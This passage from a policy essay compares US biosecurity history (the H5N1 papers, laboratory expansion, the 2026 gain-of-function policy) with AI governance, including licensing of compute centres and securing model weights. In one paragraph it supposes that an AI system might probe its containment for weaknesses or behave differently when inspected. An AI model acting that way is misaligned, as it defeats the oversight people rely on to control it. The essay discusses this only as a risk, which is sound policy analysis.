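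The number of cleared university staff rose from 2,309 to 3,110 in four years, which gave the country more people able to respond to an outbreak. But GAO found no national standards for training them, and the Texas case shows the danger of that. Independent experts were also useful. Without scientists outside the FBI, nobody could have checked its genetic evidence. When the first federal Covid tests were found to be faulty in February 2020, some university laboratories had working tests of their own, although federal rules kept most of these laboratories from using them on patients until the end of the month.

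Many of these benefits did not require more people to work on the most dangerous agents. A Covid test needs only fragments of the virus's genetic code, and NIH scientists helped design a vaccine from the published sequence. Similarly, a government could pay many universities to test AI models and repair software but let few of them hold the weights of the most dangerous models.

### The H5N1 papers and the funding pause

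In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. The virus had rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That December, a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods.

Supporters of full publication said that health agencies needed the details to recognise a dangerous virus in the wild, and that other scientists could not check incomplete papers. Opponents feared that someone would copy the work. Officials found no practical way to share the methods only with people who needed them, as a compromise. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice,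 unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

The board intervened only after the teams had finished their experiments, reviewers had read the papers, and one scientist had described the results at a conference. The government's 2012 policy moved the check earlier by asking agencies to review seven categories of research on 15 listed agents and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review before funding.

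This is a warning for AI builders that would train a model before deciding whether to publish it. But withholding a model's weights usually gives up fewer benefits than withholding a scientific method, because outsiders can still use the model online.

### American policy in 2026

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which older rules applied in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after the deadline.

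The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work likely to have serious consequences for society by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily or resist treatment. The ban covers any harmful agent, not just those on a fixed list. A single independent body will review research that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days, and can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is harmless. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from life sciences grants for up to five years. The policy only advises journals to consider stricter review of papers on such research.

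Guidance for universities was due in mid-November, although another clause gives agencies until mid-January. A suspension of possibly dangerous projects, which began in 2025, continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the suspension has stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that helps prevent disease.

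The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country or organisation that the government lists as a concern. A university could therefore train a model to design viruses, but the rules would apply if it sought funding to make one of those viruses. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

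The other gap is privately funded research, which federal biosafety policy generally doesn't cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. American AI laws have nearly the opposite gap, since they mostly don't cover public and nonprofit builders.

### Testing the comparison with AI

Laboratory licensing carries over fairly well to AI. In Britain in 2009, a new high-containment laboratory needed a regulator's consent or licence before it could begin work with genetically modified human pathogens or with animal pathogens. Inspectors often also advised on the building's design, while changes were still cheap. The American system registered laboratories according to the agents they held, so nobody had a full list of places able to handle dangerous material. An AI regulator could register every computing centre able to train a dangerous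 model, and require a licence before anyone starts such a training run.

A trusted employee can copy an AI model's weights, just as one can steal spores from a laboratory, and background checks may miss the thief in either case. AI developers may be better able to guard against this, because they can count files and limit how fast data leaves a building, whereas biologists cannot count microbes exactly. At Fort Detrick, ordinary measurement error could have hidden the loss of up to 5 per cent of the spores in a flask, and a thief could have grown more from a tiny sample.

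Even someone with full instructions for a biological attack needs a pathogen, equipment and practical skill, which gives governments several chances to intervene. In June 2026, for example, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking Congress to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A person who obtains model weights needs only chips to run them, and anyone can rent chips. Microbes also multiply, but somebody has to keep them alive and move them, whereas a file can reach thousands of people in a day. One security failure could therefore end control of a model faster and more completely than one theft would end control of a pathogen.

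An AI system may also act by itself, for example by looking for weaknesses in its containment or behaving differently when inspected. A virus can spread without anyone intending it, but it does neither of these things, and biosafety rules assume a hazard that is passive in this way. The history of biosecurity therefore offers little evidence about loss of control, beyond showing that people neglect routine precautions, and almost none about a seizure of power.

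### What each side can take from the history

Advocates of nonproliferation can argue that the United States responded to an attack, apparently from inside its own biodefence programme, by training more people who could carry out another. Filippa Lentzos, a co-founder of the project that maps these laboratories, says that risks rise with the number of laboratories and people, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That follows arithmetically unless each laboratory becomes safer as others open. It is impossible to tell from the record how much the risk rose, and no comparable attack by an American laboratory insider has come to light since 2001. That is mildly reassuring about deliberate misuse by vetted staff, but it is not evidence about open-weight models, which anyone can use without vetting.

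Supporters of public builders can point to the vaccines, the state laboratories and the scientists who could check the government's claims. A few secret laboratories could not have provided all of these benefits. But the history doesn't show that public institutions are naturally more careful or more open than companies. Texas A&M hid an infection, the Beijing outbreak began in a national institute, and the Army certified the man whom the FBI later blamed. Without accident rates for each sector, nobody can say whether companies would have done better.

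The American experience is most useful as a guide to what to do first. The government funded laboratories first, and eight years after the 2001 anthrax letters it still had no full count of the laboratories. Meanwhile, the main regulator's budget fell by 15 per cent in four years. A government that wants more AI builders could instead fund inspectors and compulsory incident reporting before chips, and increase the inspectors' budget each time another builder becomes able to train a dangerous model.
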